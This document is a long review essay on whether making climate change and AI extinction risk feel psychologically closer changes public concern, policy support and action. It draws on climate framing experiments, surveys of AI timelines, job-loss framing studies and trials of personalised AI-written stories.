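When Brügger and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2015, they knew of only three experiments that had varied how close climate change seemed. In one, people read about climate trends in either their region or the whole country. In another, they saw texts, maps and photographs of flooding from rising seas in either the British city where the study took place or continental Europe. The near version did not increase support for addressing climate change in either of these experiments.

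The remaining experiment used posters. Some people saw a poster about a local impact (forest fires, a beetle infestation or rising seas, depending on where they lived), others saw one about sea levels rising worldwide, and a control group saw no poster. Compared with no poster, the local poster made people detectably more willing to address climate change, and the global poster did not. This doesn't show that the local poster worked better than the global one, because the experimenters never compared the two directly. Their effects could have been almost the same size, with only the local poster's effect just large enough to detect.

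The posters also differed in more than distance, since a beetle infestation is a different kind of harm from a rising sea. Differences in severity are a particular problem, because in a country like Britain the nearest effects of climate change are often not the worst ones. Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, found that people viewed the effects as more serious in distant places. A message about a flooded car park in Cardiff may therefore make climate change feel both closer and less serious, and the two effects on support for action could cancel out.

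In *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018), Schuldt, Rickard and Yang solved this problem by keeping the harm the same and changing only how near it seemed. They chose the Maldives, a remote island nation that faces severe effects from climate change. In two experiments, Americans did a visual task that portrayed the islands as either relatively near or far, and then judged how far away the islands were. In one experiment, participants also watched a video about the islands' vulnerability and summarised it.

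The task led people in the "near" group to judge the Maldives to be closer and to describe the effects of climate change there in more concrete language, but they did not support climate policy any more than the "far" group did. This is probably the cleanest test of spatial distance. However, while the task made the victims seem closer, it didn't make American participants expect to be harmed themselves.

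*Taking climate change here and now* (2018) reports an experiment in which 1,086 adults saw the impact of climate change on either a nearby, familiar example or a distant, unfamiliar one. With the nearby example, people on the left and right disagreed less about climate change itself. But it did not change what they wanted done. Their support for climate policy and their environmental action varied with their cultural outlook and environmental values, whichever example they saw.

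At least one study, however, did find an increase in action. In *Climate Change in Your Backyard*, Sparks gave some Californians messages emphasising that climate change was happening here and now, then measured whether they wrote to policymakers. Those who read the messages did so 11% more than a placebo group. This shows that a near message can mobilise people to take the kind of political action campaigners want. But Sparks did not test an equally worrying message about distant harm, so some or all of the 11% could come from reading about climate change, whether near or distant.

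### Why a nearer threat can fail

Brügger and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing gains in support. One is that people do not necessarily care most about what is nearest. Someone who has spent her whole life in one valley may be moved by a threat to its forest, while a new neighbour who thinks of herself as a citizen of the world may care more about the Maldives. Other people feel attached to several places, or to none. A local message should therefore work on those who love the threatened place, its people or its landscape, and have little effect on others.

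Another explanation comes from construal-level theory, which predicts that closeness draws attention away from values. People with strong environmental values might then act less because they are thinking about what insulation costs. This is the weakest of the explanations, given the results of the CLIMR replication.

People may also care about the place but defend themselves against the message because a threat to their home is unpleasant to think about. Some may act if they know of something useful to do, but those who don't can relieve the discomfort by avoiding the news, doubting the science or deciding that the problem is up to governments and large companies. Climate messages can make people feel guilty as well as afraid. A driver who learns that car exhaust is helping to flood her own street may find it easier to dispute the flood forecast than to accept part of the blame.

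Brügger and colleagues proposed these explanations for disappointing results and did not test them in new experiments. Together, the explanations could account for a nearer threat increasing action, leaving it unchanged or reducing it, so almost any result would fit. They are useful only if researchers first measure how attached people are to a place, or whether they know of something they can do, and then predict who will respond.

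### Was climate change distant in the first place?

A simpler explanation is that most people did not feel distant from climate change, so there was little distance to remove. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a systematic review, found little evidence that distance was a major barrier to action. In opinion polls, most people saw climate change as happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and reducing distance did not reliably get people to do more.

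For Britain in 2010, van Valkengoed and colleagues' description is roughly right about place but less clearly right about time and social distance. In the older British survey, most respondents expected climate change to affect their area, but slightly fewer than half said that Britain was already feeling the effects or that people like them would be hit hard. Events since then have probably made climate change feel closer in all three respects.

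Mistakenly believing that the public sees climate change as distant could itself do harm. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), a commentary on the review, notes that experts have long presented distance as a major barrier to climate action. Campaigns based on that view spend money telling people what they already think. Van Valkengoed suggested to the news site Grist that believing others see global warming as remote could also help explain why people underestimate how much others care about it. Americans greatly underestimate how popular climate policies are, and believing that support is low gives people less reason to organise and politicians less reason to legislate.

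The review leaves open the possibility that distance matters for some people. If 60% of people already think climate change is close, a message about closeness will have no effect on them, but it could persuade some of the other 40%. An experiment that reported only the average effect could easily miss this. Detecting it would take a much larger experiment, with enough people who started out unconvinced.

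### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They invited researchers around the world to propose short interventions that might change what people thought or did about climate change. They received 36 proposals, merged similar ones, dropped those that would not work internationally and kept 11. Specialists in the theory behind each intervention then criticised the drafts, and local teams translated them.

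Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the study. Vlasceanu and colleagues analysed the 59,440 who passed two attention checks and correctly finished a practice round of one task. They had randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. This left roughly 5,000 people in each group, far more than in most earlier climate experiments. Because one of the attention checks and the practice round came after the intervention, longer or duller interventions could have lost more of their less patient participants. Vlasceanu and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions risk selection bias.

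They then measured four things.

- For belief, people rated the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency".
- For policy support, they said how far they agreed with nine measures, including higher taxes on fossil fuels, more public transport and the protection of forests.
- For sharing, they said whether they would post a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on their own social media.
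- For effort, they could plant real trees by doing a tedious task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree. They could stop whenever they liked.

| Outcome | Average level | Best intervention | Gain over the control group (94% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
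| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | 85.7 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | 72.2 | Writing a letter to a future generation | 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | 56.9% | Text meant to cause negative emotions | 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Pages of the tree task (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None | None |

The 94% range has a 94% chance of containing the true effect, according to the statistical model. No intervention ranked first on more than one outcome, and none increased tree planting.

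#### Making climate change feel closer

People in the distance group read that climate change was already affecting every region of the world, then read about two recent disasters in their own region. Americans read about the record heatwave of 2021 and about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then ticked which parts of their lives they thought climate change affects, from food to mental health, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they imagined the consequences happening today and wrote a few sentences about how they, their family and their community would be affected.

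The intervention designed to make climate change feel closer raised belief more than any other, but by only 2.3 points. Belief already averaged almost 86 out of 100, so it could rise by only about 14 points. The intervention also did more than reduce distance. It began by telling people, "There is no doubt that humans are the main driver of climate change", and one of the four belief statements was "Human activities are causing climate change". Some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

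The effect of making climate change feel closer depended on how strongly people already believed in it. Belief rose most among people who were unsure, and also rose among some sceptics, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues defined as those with an initial belief below 35. We would expect this if distance matters mainly to the minority who feel it. Policy support rose among people with moderate to high initial belief but barely changed among sceptics, even though some of them had become more convinced that climate change was real.

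People in this group also seemed to plant *fewer* trees than the control group.

#### Negative emotions

The negative-emotion intervention was meant to test the bleak style of much climate journalism. Participants rated how hopeful, anxious, helpless or guilty they felt about climate change, read alarming text with pictures, and then rated their emotions again. The text told readers who worried only about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

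This text increased willingness to share the climate fact by 12.1%, the largest gain in the study. Even people who generally did not believe in climate change became more willing to share it. But among people whose initial belief was low to moderate, the text seemed to reduce support for climate policy, and it also appeared to reduce tree planting.

#### Collective action and letters to the future

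Participants in the collective-action intervention, which was about collective efficacy, read that there was still time to make a difference if people came together to demand change. They also read about past successes, such as the restoration of the ozone layer, and about protests that had pushed the governors of five Midwestern states to build a charging network for electric cars. The intervention raised belief in climate change most among people who were unsure, and raised policy support among those who already believed at least moderately. It had little effect on sceptics' policy support. Vlasceanu and colleagues list it neither among the four interventions that appeared to reduce tree planting nor among the five that seemed to increase it once the analysis allowed for how long each intervention took.

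The future-generation letter increased policy support the most. Participants thought of a child under five, imagined that child as a 30-year-old parent in 2055, and wrote to the family about what they had done, and wanted to do, to leave it a healthy planet. Unlike the other interventions, the letter increased policy support at nearly every level of initial belief. It made the victims socially close but set the scene more than 30 years in the future, so it is hard to classify by distance. It also made people describe their own contribution, so it might have worked through pride or a sense of commitment instead of distance.

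#### Why nobody planted more trees

The four interventions that appeared to reduce planting were the distance exercise, the negative-emotion text, the future-generation letter and an appeal to work together with compatriots. They also took the longest. People who had just spent several minutes writing about their family's future may have had less patience for picking out numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the shorter ones seemed to increase planting, but some of the longer ones still seemed to reduce it. They had not planned this analysis, and adjusting for time can't fully separate an intervention's length from its content.

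Alternatively, people who had just read about vast destruction may have thought that eight trees would make no difference. Vlasceanu and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They also considered whether people felt they had done enough after supporting a policy or agreeing to share a fact. That seems less likely, because people who supported climate policy more, or were willing to share the fact, planted more trees.

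In a linked study of the American participants, academics predicted the interventions' effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group predicted tree planting accurately compared with simple rules, such as assuming that no intervention would have any effect.

### Changing one distance at a time

The distance exercise in the 63-country study changed every kind of distance at once. It described recent events in the reader's own region, affecting the reader's own family, and called them certain. If it worked, nobody could tell which kind of closeness was responsible. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* described natural disasters to 700 Republicans and varied each kind of distance, and the severity of the disaster, independently. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same method for AI regulation.

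Social closeness was the only distance that consistently made attitudes to climate change more favourable to action, by 2 to 5 percentage points. More severe disasters also consistently made attitudes more favourable. With 700 people, the experiment could have missed small effects of the other distances.

The result helps explain why posters about local floods achieve so little. These Republicans cared about who suffered, and the victims of a local flood may not be people they see as their own. The result for severity also supports the suspicion that some earlier experiments failed because the nearer threat was also the milder one. But the researchers chose Republicans because climate change divides Americans by party, and group loyalty might matter less on an issue that doesn't.

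### From closeness to concern, support and effort

The evidence that closeness and concern are linked is reasonably good. The link is strong in surveys but much smaller in experiments, where the best intervention raised belief by 2.3 points. The belief scale measured something close to concern, since it included the statement that climate change seriously threatens humanity. The gap between the surveys and the experiments suggests that much of the survey association arises because concern makes climate change feel close, or because general scepticism affects both.

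The link from concern to support is weaker. Concerned people tend to want more done, and in the 2010 survey concern predicted willingness to save energy far better than distance did. But frightening text meant to cause concern reduced policy support among the less convinced. Making the harm look near brought people's views of climate change closer together, but their policy preferences still followed their values. A likely reason is that values produce both concern and support, so frightening someone who doesn't share those values adds concern without adding much support.

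In each of the 12 groups in the 63-country study, people who supported climate policy more also planted more trees. But the letter, which increased support the most, seemed to reduce planting. People who care more do more, but a few minutes of writing can change someone's answer on a scale without making them care much more. The effort required also matters. Nearly every intervention made people more willing to share a post, which takes seconds, but none made them do more of the tree-planting task, which required the patience to identify hundreds of numbers.

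*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports a later contest between messages, also found that another popular idea did not work. Telling people their own carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour, although major environmental agencies widely promote this approach. Other strategies in the contest did better, so this failure does not mean messages can never produce action.

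### Dangers that nobody has experienced

Closeness may work differently for AI. Climate researchers had to work with people who already felt close to the problem. That is less of an obstacle for AI, because most Americans still don't name it when asked what could cause human extinction.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personalised stories worked best on people who knew little about an issue. In their experiment on science funding, the stories raised support by 0.32 SD more than an expert's story did among people with low familiarity, but hardly changed support among people with higher familiarity. The stories also increased closeness, mainly by reducing the number of people who felt the issue had very little to do with their lives. The researchers had expected support to rise more for satellite cybersecurity because it is less politically divisive than science funding. AI is a new issue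 to many people and, so far, less divided by party than climate change is. For these reasons, a story about AI should change more minds than one about climate change.

However, support for AI safety measures is already very high, so messages that present AI risk as close have little room to increase it. The remaining question is whether they can lead people to give the issue higher priority or take action.

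Climate campaigners can also point to real disasters. Brügger and colleagues describe a study in which Britons who had recently been through a flood were more concerned about climate change, more confident that they could help limit it and more willing to save energy than those who had not. Other studies found no such difference. The results are more consistent among people who blamed climate change for their experience. An experience therefore seems to change people's minds only if they connect it to the larger risk. When an AI system causes a small accident, some people will see it as a warning about advanced AI, while others will blame a careless company. Only the first group will have reason to become more worried about extinction.

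The trade-off between nearness and severity also looks different for AI risk. A flood in Cardiff is only a small part of the harm from climate change, whereas human extinction would kill everyone in Cardiff. A campaigner can therefore make extinction feel closer without making it sound milder, as long as she doesn't replace it with a more familiar harm, such as software that rejects a job application. Guilt should also be less of an obstacle, since Ruth drives a car but has never trained an AI model.

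Most importantly, climate researchers have usually asked people for private sacrifices, such as using less energy or doing a dull task to plant trees. Ruth can't reduce the risk of extinction from AI much by changing her own habits, but she can write to her representative, sign a petition or change her vote. The closest match among the climate experiments is the one in which Californians wrote to policymakers, and a message about the here and now did increase action in that experiment.

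## Does making AI risk feel closer change what people support?

A message can make AI risk feel closer only to people who thought it was far away, and many Americans already expect powerful AI soon. In one experiment, researchers told different groups that AI would take jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the nearer dates did not increase support for any policy. Stories set in a person's own life raised support more, but by a lot on one issue and only a little on another.

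### When do people expect powerful AI?

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens how AI's ability to think compared with the average person's. Most said AI was already better (33%) or about the same (25%), while 29% said it was worse.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, found that only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. Even so, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

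People give later dates when a question specifies what the AI has to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast for when AI would succeed at such tasks 80% of the time was 2037 among the public, 2030 among AI experts, and 2028 among superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The public also guessed that the best AI would manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had managed slightly longer ones by 8 May, before the survey closed.

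People who expect expert-level AI in two years should also expect it to be able to do a day's programming by then. But people can call a chatbot expert-level because it answers medical questions like a doctor, without expecting it to complete a long task on its own.

Surveys also differ in how they treat people who answer "never". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 Americans' median estimates were two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years until superintelligence. These medians exclude everyone who thought the technologies would never arrive, and the Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, did not define either term for respondents.

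People who answer "never" can be a majority. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers and robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and they typically expected this to take more than 20 years. Slightly more, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some respondents may think a machine could escape human control without being able to do every job, or they may not have compared their two answers.

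Many Americans have expected advanced AI to arrive soon since at least 2019. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published that year, reported that the median American saw a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. AI researchers in a 2018 paper had put the chance at 50% by 2061. More recently, Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

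The Sentience Institute argued that policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people think such systems will arrive within five years. This applies the distance hypothesis to time, and an experiment has since tested a version of it.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned people to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date.

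Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about job loss and how much they supported several policies, including limits on automation, job retraining, more funding for AI research and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

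Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The 2026 group was not the most worried or the most supportive of these policies, as it should have been if closeness in time creates urgency. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry. According to one line in UC Merced's longer account, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this conflicts with the abstract.

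Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a prediction and found that they were modestly more concerned than the control group about technology causing unemployment. Their policy preferences did not change. The rise in concern is weak evidence for the distance hypothesis, because the pooled group mixes people who read about job losses in 2026 with people who read about losses in 2060. A simpler explanation is that an expert warning of mass job losses worries people a little, whatever date it gives.

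The result for 2060 also doesn't show that distant dates are more worrying than near ones, because the effects of the other dates could have been almost as large, as with the climate posters. The experiment could have missed small effects. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. So a nearer date might still have a small effect on support, but probably not a large one.

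### Why the date made so little difference

Menon and Zhang described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", and a Forecasting Research Institute survey provides some evidence for this. It asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

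But people's opinions about AI are not fixed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the same panel of Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the movement must come from careless answering, which would make opinions look less stable than they are. The average answer to that question hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so opinions can shift within four months, at least about things that might be built nearby.

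Participants may also have disbelieved the 2026 date, which was less than three years away in March 2024. Ruth's school took three years to replace its accounting software, so she would have had good reason to doubt that AI would replace its teachers by 2026. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it was more credible, but they did not measure how credible people found the forecasts.

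This explanation seems to clash with the 2023 survey in which Americans expected AGI in two years, unless people think that very capable AI will arrive soon but that employers will be slow to replace staff with it. Either way, the texts only slightly changed participants' estimates of when automation would happen, so the experiment can't show much about how people would respond if the danger really did feel closer.

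The choice of harm also matters, because giving a date for job losses doesn't make the risk feel closer to someone who has retired. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey of 2026, 30% of respondents were not working, including 73% of those aged 65 and over, and only 29% worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Extinction, by contrast, would affect retired people as much as workers. The choice of policy matters too, because Americans have argued about basic income for years and many may have made up their minds, while compulsory testing of AI models is a newer idea. Finding no effect on support for basic income therefore doesn't imply there would be none on support for testing.

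The survey is also old by the standards of AI. Menon and Zhang collected their answers two and a half years before the Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. That poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, in March 2026, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who have seen AI outpace their expectations may find a near date more believable than people did in 2024. But they may also feel that AI is close already, so repeating the experiment today could produce a larger or smaller effect.

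A short timeline may also suggest that it is too late to act. If Ruth reads that AI will replace school accountants in 2026, she may think there isn't time for Congress to pass a law or for her to retrain. A date of 2060 would leave decades for both. The nearer date would then make the danger feel more urgent but the remedies feel less useful, and the two effects could cancel out. Menon and Zhang did not ask whether people thought the policies could still work, so their results can't confirm this. A follow-up study could ask this, or add a sentence to some of the texts explaining what a government could do before the date arrives.

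Another possible explanation is that a few paragraphs are too little to change what people want from government, but an experiment in three countries makes this less likely.

### Political statements instead of dates

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Each statement was three paragraphs long, and participants had to answer questions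 about it correctly before continuing.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave two reasons, and chose the policies they liked from a list of nine. They could also choose one of three real Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements, or decline. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed responses compared with the control group.

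| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

So a short text can change whether people want the government to do something about AI. Before reading the statements, participants described in their own words how AI was affecting jobs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. These results suggest that a brief text can change beliefs about AI and jobs, even among people who started out with the opposite view.

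The results for specific policies look more like Menon and Zhang's. All the statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, by similar amounts. If fear of job losses were driving this, the pessimistic statement should have raised support much more than the optimistic one. The statements may just have got people thinking about the subject. The difference was clearer for taxing companies that use robots, which people supported more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

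Agreeing that politicians should intervene is easier than choosing how. Menon and Zhang asked mainly about particular measures, so they might have found a larger shift in opinion if they had asked whether the government should do something. The texts also differed in content as well as length. A politician who predicts job losses and promises to prevent them gives people a reason to want action, while people who read a dated forecast learn only when the losses are expected.

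The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but did not change people's willingness to sign a petition. Ruth would show this pattern if she became more certain that Congress should act but still didn't write to it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* concludes that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but this applies only to the optimistic and balanced statements.

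About 43% of the whole sample chose a petition to sign, but only around 3% signed one on Change.org. Battiston and colleagues had wanted people to sign as soon as they chose a petition, but the polling company required the link to come at the end of the survey, and some people may have lost interest by then. The researchers could not match the signatures to the groups, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed.

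The effects did not last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. A sample of that size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could have missed a small remaining one. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys, and either could have outweighed the effect of a statement that people had read once.

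### Stories set in the reader's own life

Knowing when something will happen doesn't tell people how it would affect them. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine to write stories that show people those personal effects. They tested it on science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not on AI risk, so their results are only weak evidence of how such stories would affect views on AI.

The system uses four AI agents, each with its own job.

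1. The participant fills in a form about her circumstances, and the system turns her answers into a short profile.
2. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event begins for this particular person.
3. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect her life.
4. The Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast into a plot.
5. The participant reads the opening and continues the story herself. When she pauses, the Autocompleter uses her profile, the plot and what she has written so far to suggest the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

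If Ruth used the Autocompleter to write about a cyberattack on satellites, the story might open with the school's card machines failing on the morning she has to pay the caterers. She would then write about what she did next. Early versions sometimes finished a sentence with an emotion the user did not feel, and people objected, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. In the experiments, participants accepted about 17% of its suggestions. The system mostly contributed physical detail, while participants added worry, panic and other feelings.

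#### The two experiments

In the science-funding experiment, participants spent about six minutes writing with an AI about the 14-month wait for a specialist. In the satellite experiment, they spent seven minutes writing about an attack that disrupted everyday life. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story by an expert, and the other used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second comparison separates the effect of the topic from the effect of writing with an AI for several minutes.

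| Effect of the As-If Machine (SD) | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

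Writing a personal story did not change attitudes toward science funding detectably more than writing about a celebrity did. Reading the expert's story did no better. That story, which other researchers had used before to encourage support for science, was about a girl whose cancer was cured with a new immunotherapy. People who read it ended up, if anything, slightly less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

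Ashkinaze and colleagues think that opinions on science funding were harder to change than opinions on satellite cybersecurity because people had already formed them. News outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much in the previous two years. Political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9%) than to satellite cybersecurity (0.7%), though little in either case. AI falls somewhere between the two issues. News outlets cover it heavily, and 76% of respondents in the Annenberg panel had heard at least a moderate amount about it, but the parties disagree less about AI safety than about many older issues.

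The attitude questions also differed. The science-funding experiment had only two: how much American science had benefited the respondent, and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The first is partly about the past, so a story about a future wait for a doctor is unlikely to change the answer much. After those answers changed little, Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the questions with seven about the importance of satellite security, spending on it and willingness to oppose cuts. Some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 SD may therefore come from better questions.

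The seven satellite questions included intentions to vote against candidates or ballot measures that would cut funding. On these, people who wrote with the system scored 0.41 SD higher than people who read the expert's story. This is one of the few signs that closeness could affect political behaviour, but people may not vote as they intend. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything straight after the task, and the effects of Battiston and colleagues' statements had disappeared within two months.

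#### When personal stories go wrong

Participants' comments point to two problems that a story about an AI catastrophe would probably share. First, readers may reject concrete details. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Second, readers may find the story implausible, which was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a story about human extinction would be even harder to believe. But attitudes changed more in the experiment that drew more complaints about implausibility, so an implausible story may still be effective.

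The other problem is that people can think about their own troubles instead of the policy. Among people who described what had not worked in the science experiment, about 13% had concentrated on their own predicament and paid less attention to science funding. Some people in the satellite experiment complained that the story did not explain how an attack had caused the disruption or how a policy could have prevented it. Ruth could write a vivid story about an AI system shutting down her town and finish it thinking about bottled water, not regulation. To affect her views on regulation, the story would have to connect the shutdown to something a government could change, such as a company's freedom to release a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

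### Did closeness cause the change in support?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate step. In the proposed chain, writing the story made the risk feel closer, and that closeness then changed attitudes.

Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write the story, so the story must have caused the average difference in closeness. The evidence that feeling closer then changed people's attitudes is weaker, because nobody was assigned to feel close. It relies on a correlation between feeling closer to an issue and having more supportive attitudes. As in the climate surveys, caring about the issue may have made it feel close. Or something else, such as a chronic illness, may have made people feel close to medical research and also want more money for it. Participants also answered both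 sets of questions in the same sitting, so the timing doesn't show which came first.

The science-funding results show how misleading the analysis could be. It estimated that closeness raised support by 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing, but the As-If Machine's total effect on support was only 0.10 SD and not significant. Closeness may really have raised support by 0.33 SD while something else about the story lowered it by about 0.23 SD, perhaps because people were thinking about their own predicament instead of the policy. Or much of the link between closeness and support may not be causal, in which case the 0.33 SD estimate is too high. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

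Ashkinaze and colleagues checked how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence both closeness and attitudes to explain away the indirect effect. It would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 in the science experiment, and about 0.6 in the satellite experiment, between the unexplained parts of the two answers. General interest in the subject might plausibly produce the lower correlation, since the same person answered both sets of questions within minutes. The higher one would be harder to produce, so the evidence for an effect through closeness is stronger in the satellite experiment.

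Even there, the story may have taught people more than how close the risk was. Many participants said they had not realised how many everyday services depend on satellites, especially card and phone payments. One wrote that the exercise "made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life". She may have become more supportive because the threat felt closer, or because it was bigger than she had thought. The climate experiments had the same difficulty separating closeness from severity. A cleaner test would have everyone write about an equally severe attack, set either in their own town or in a distant one, and compare the two groups' support.

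### One victim or many

A story can bring a danger closer by making the reader the victim or by describing what happens to one other person. Psychologists have long found that people respond more strongly to a single individual in need than to a large number, which they call the identifiable victim effect. Researchers tested whether this applies to AI risks with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Half the stories followed an individual victim, and the others described the scale of the same problem with statistics. The researchers kept length and tone similar and measured concern about AI risks before and after.

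Every story raised concern, and the stories about individuals raised it significantly more than the statistics did. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid. A mediation analysis attributed the extra concern to vividness, but this analysis has the same weakness as the one on closeness, since the researchers did not assign people to find a story vivid. The experiment measured concern but not policy support, so it can't show whether a reader who worries more about deepfakes also wants a law against them.

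Campaigners who warn about extinction have no real victim to describe, because nobody has died in an AI takeover. The experiment suggests that readers may not need the victim to be real. The most compelling of its four stories was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on real news reports. This evidence comes from a single story, though, and a nerve agent might be more alarming than a deepfake however the story is told.

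A sceptic can dismiss a character in a story about 2030 by saying that it will never happen, but he can't dismiss a real woman whose face a police computer confused with a suspect's. Describing the character's last day more precisely also gives him more details to doubt, as the complaints about the 14-month wait showed. A story like this may therefore work better on people who already think an AI catastrophe is possible but have never pictured one. Ruth is one of them. She told the pollster that AI could end humanity, but she still imagines it happening to strangers in California. Someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction would probably first need a reason to believe it could happen.

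## How can feeling powerless stop people who are afraid from acting?

People who feel powerless against a danger are often more afraid of it but may do less about it. Psychologists say that people who see nothing useful to do defend themselves against their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Economists explain doing nothing as a reasonable choice, because one person's letter almost never changes a policy. Either explanation could fit Ruth, and a campaign that wants her help would need to know which one does.

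### Why uncontrollable dangers frighten people more

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on which dangers frighten people in *Perception of risk* (1987). In this research, people rated 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactor accidents, on how risky they were and how strictly the government should regulate them. They also rated other features of each hazard, such as how new it was, how many people it could kill at once and how far those exposed could control it.

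Hazards that people rated as uncontrollable also tended to score high on dread and catastrophic potential, so Slovic combined these features into a single factor, dread risk. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Ruth's fear is easy to understand in these terms, because an AI system that escaped control could kill everyone and nobody asked her whether she accepted the risk.

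Powerlessness should therefore raise both concern and policy support. In the German survey, people who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were more likely to find the EU's planned rules too weak, which fits this prediction. But Slovic compared average ratings of different hazards, so his results don't show that making someone feel powerless makes them more afraid.

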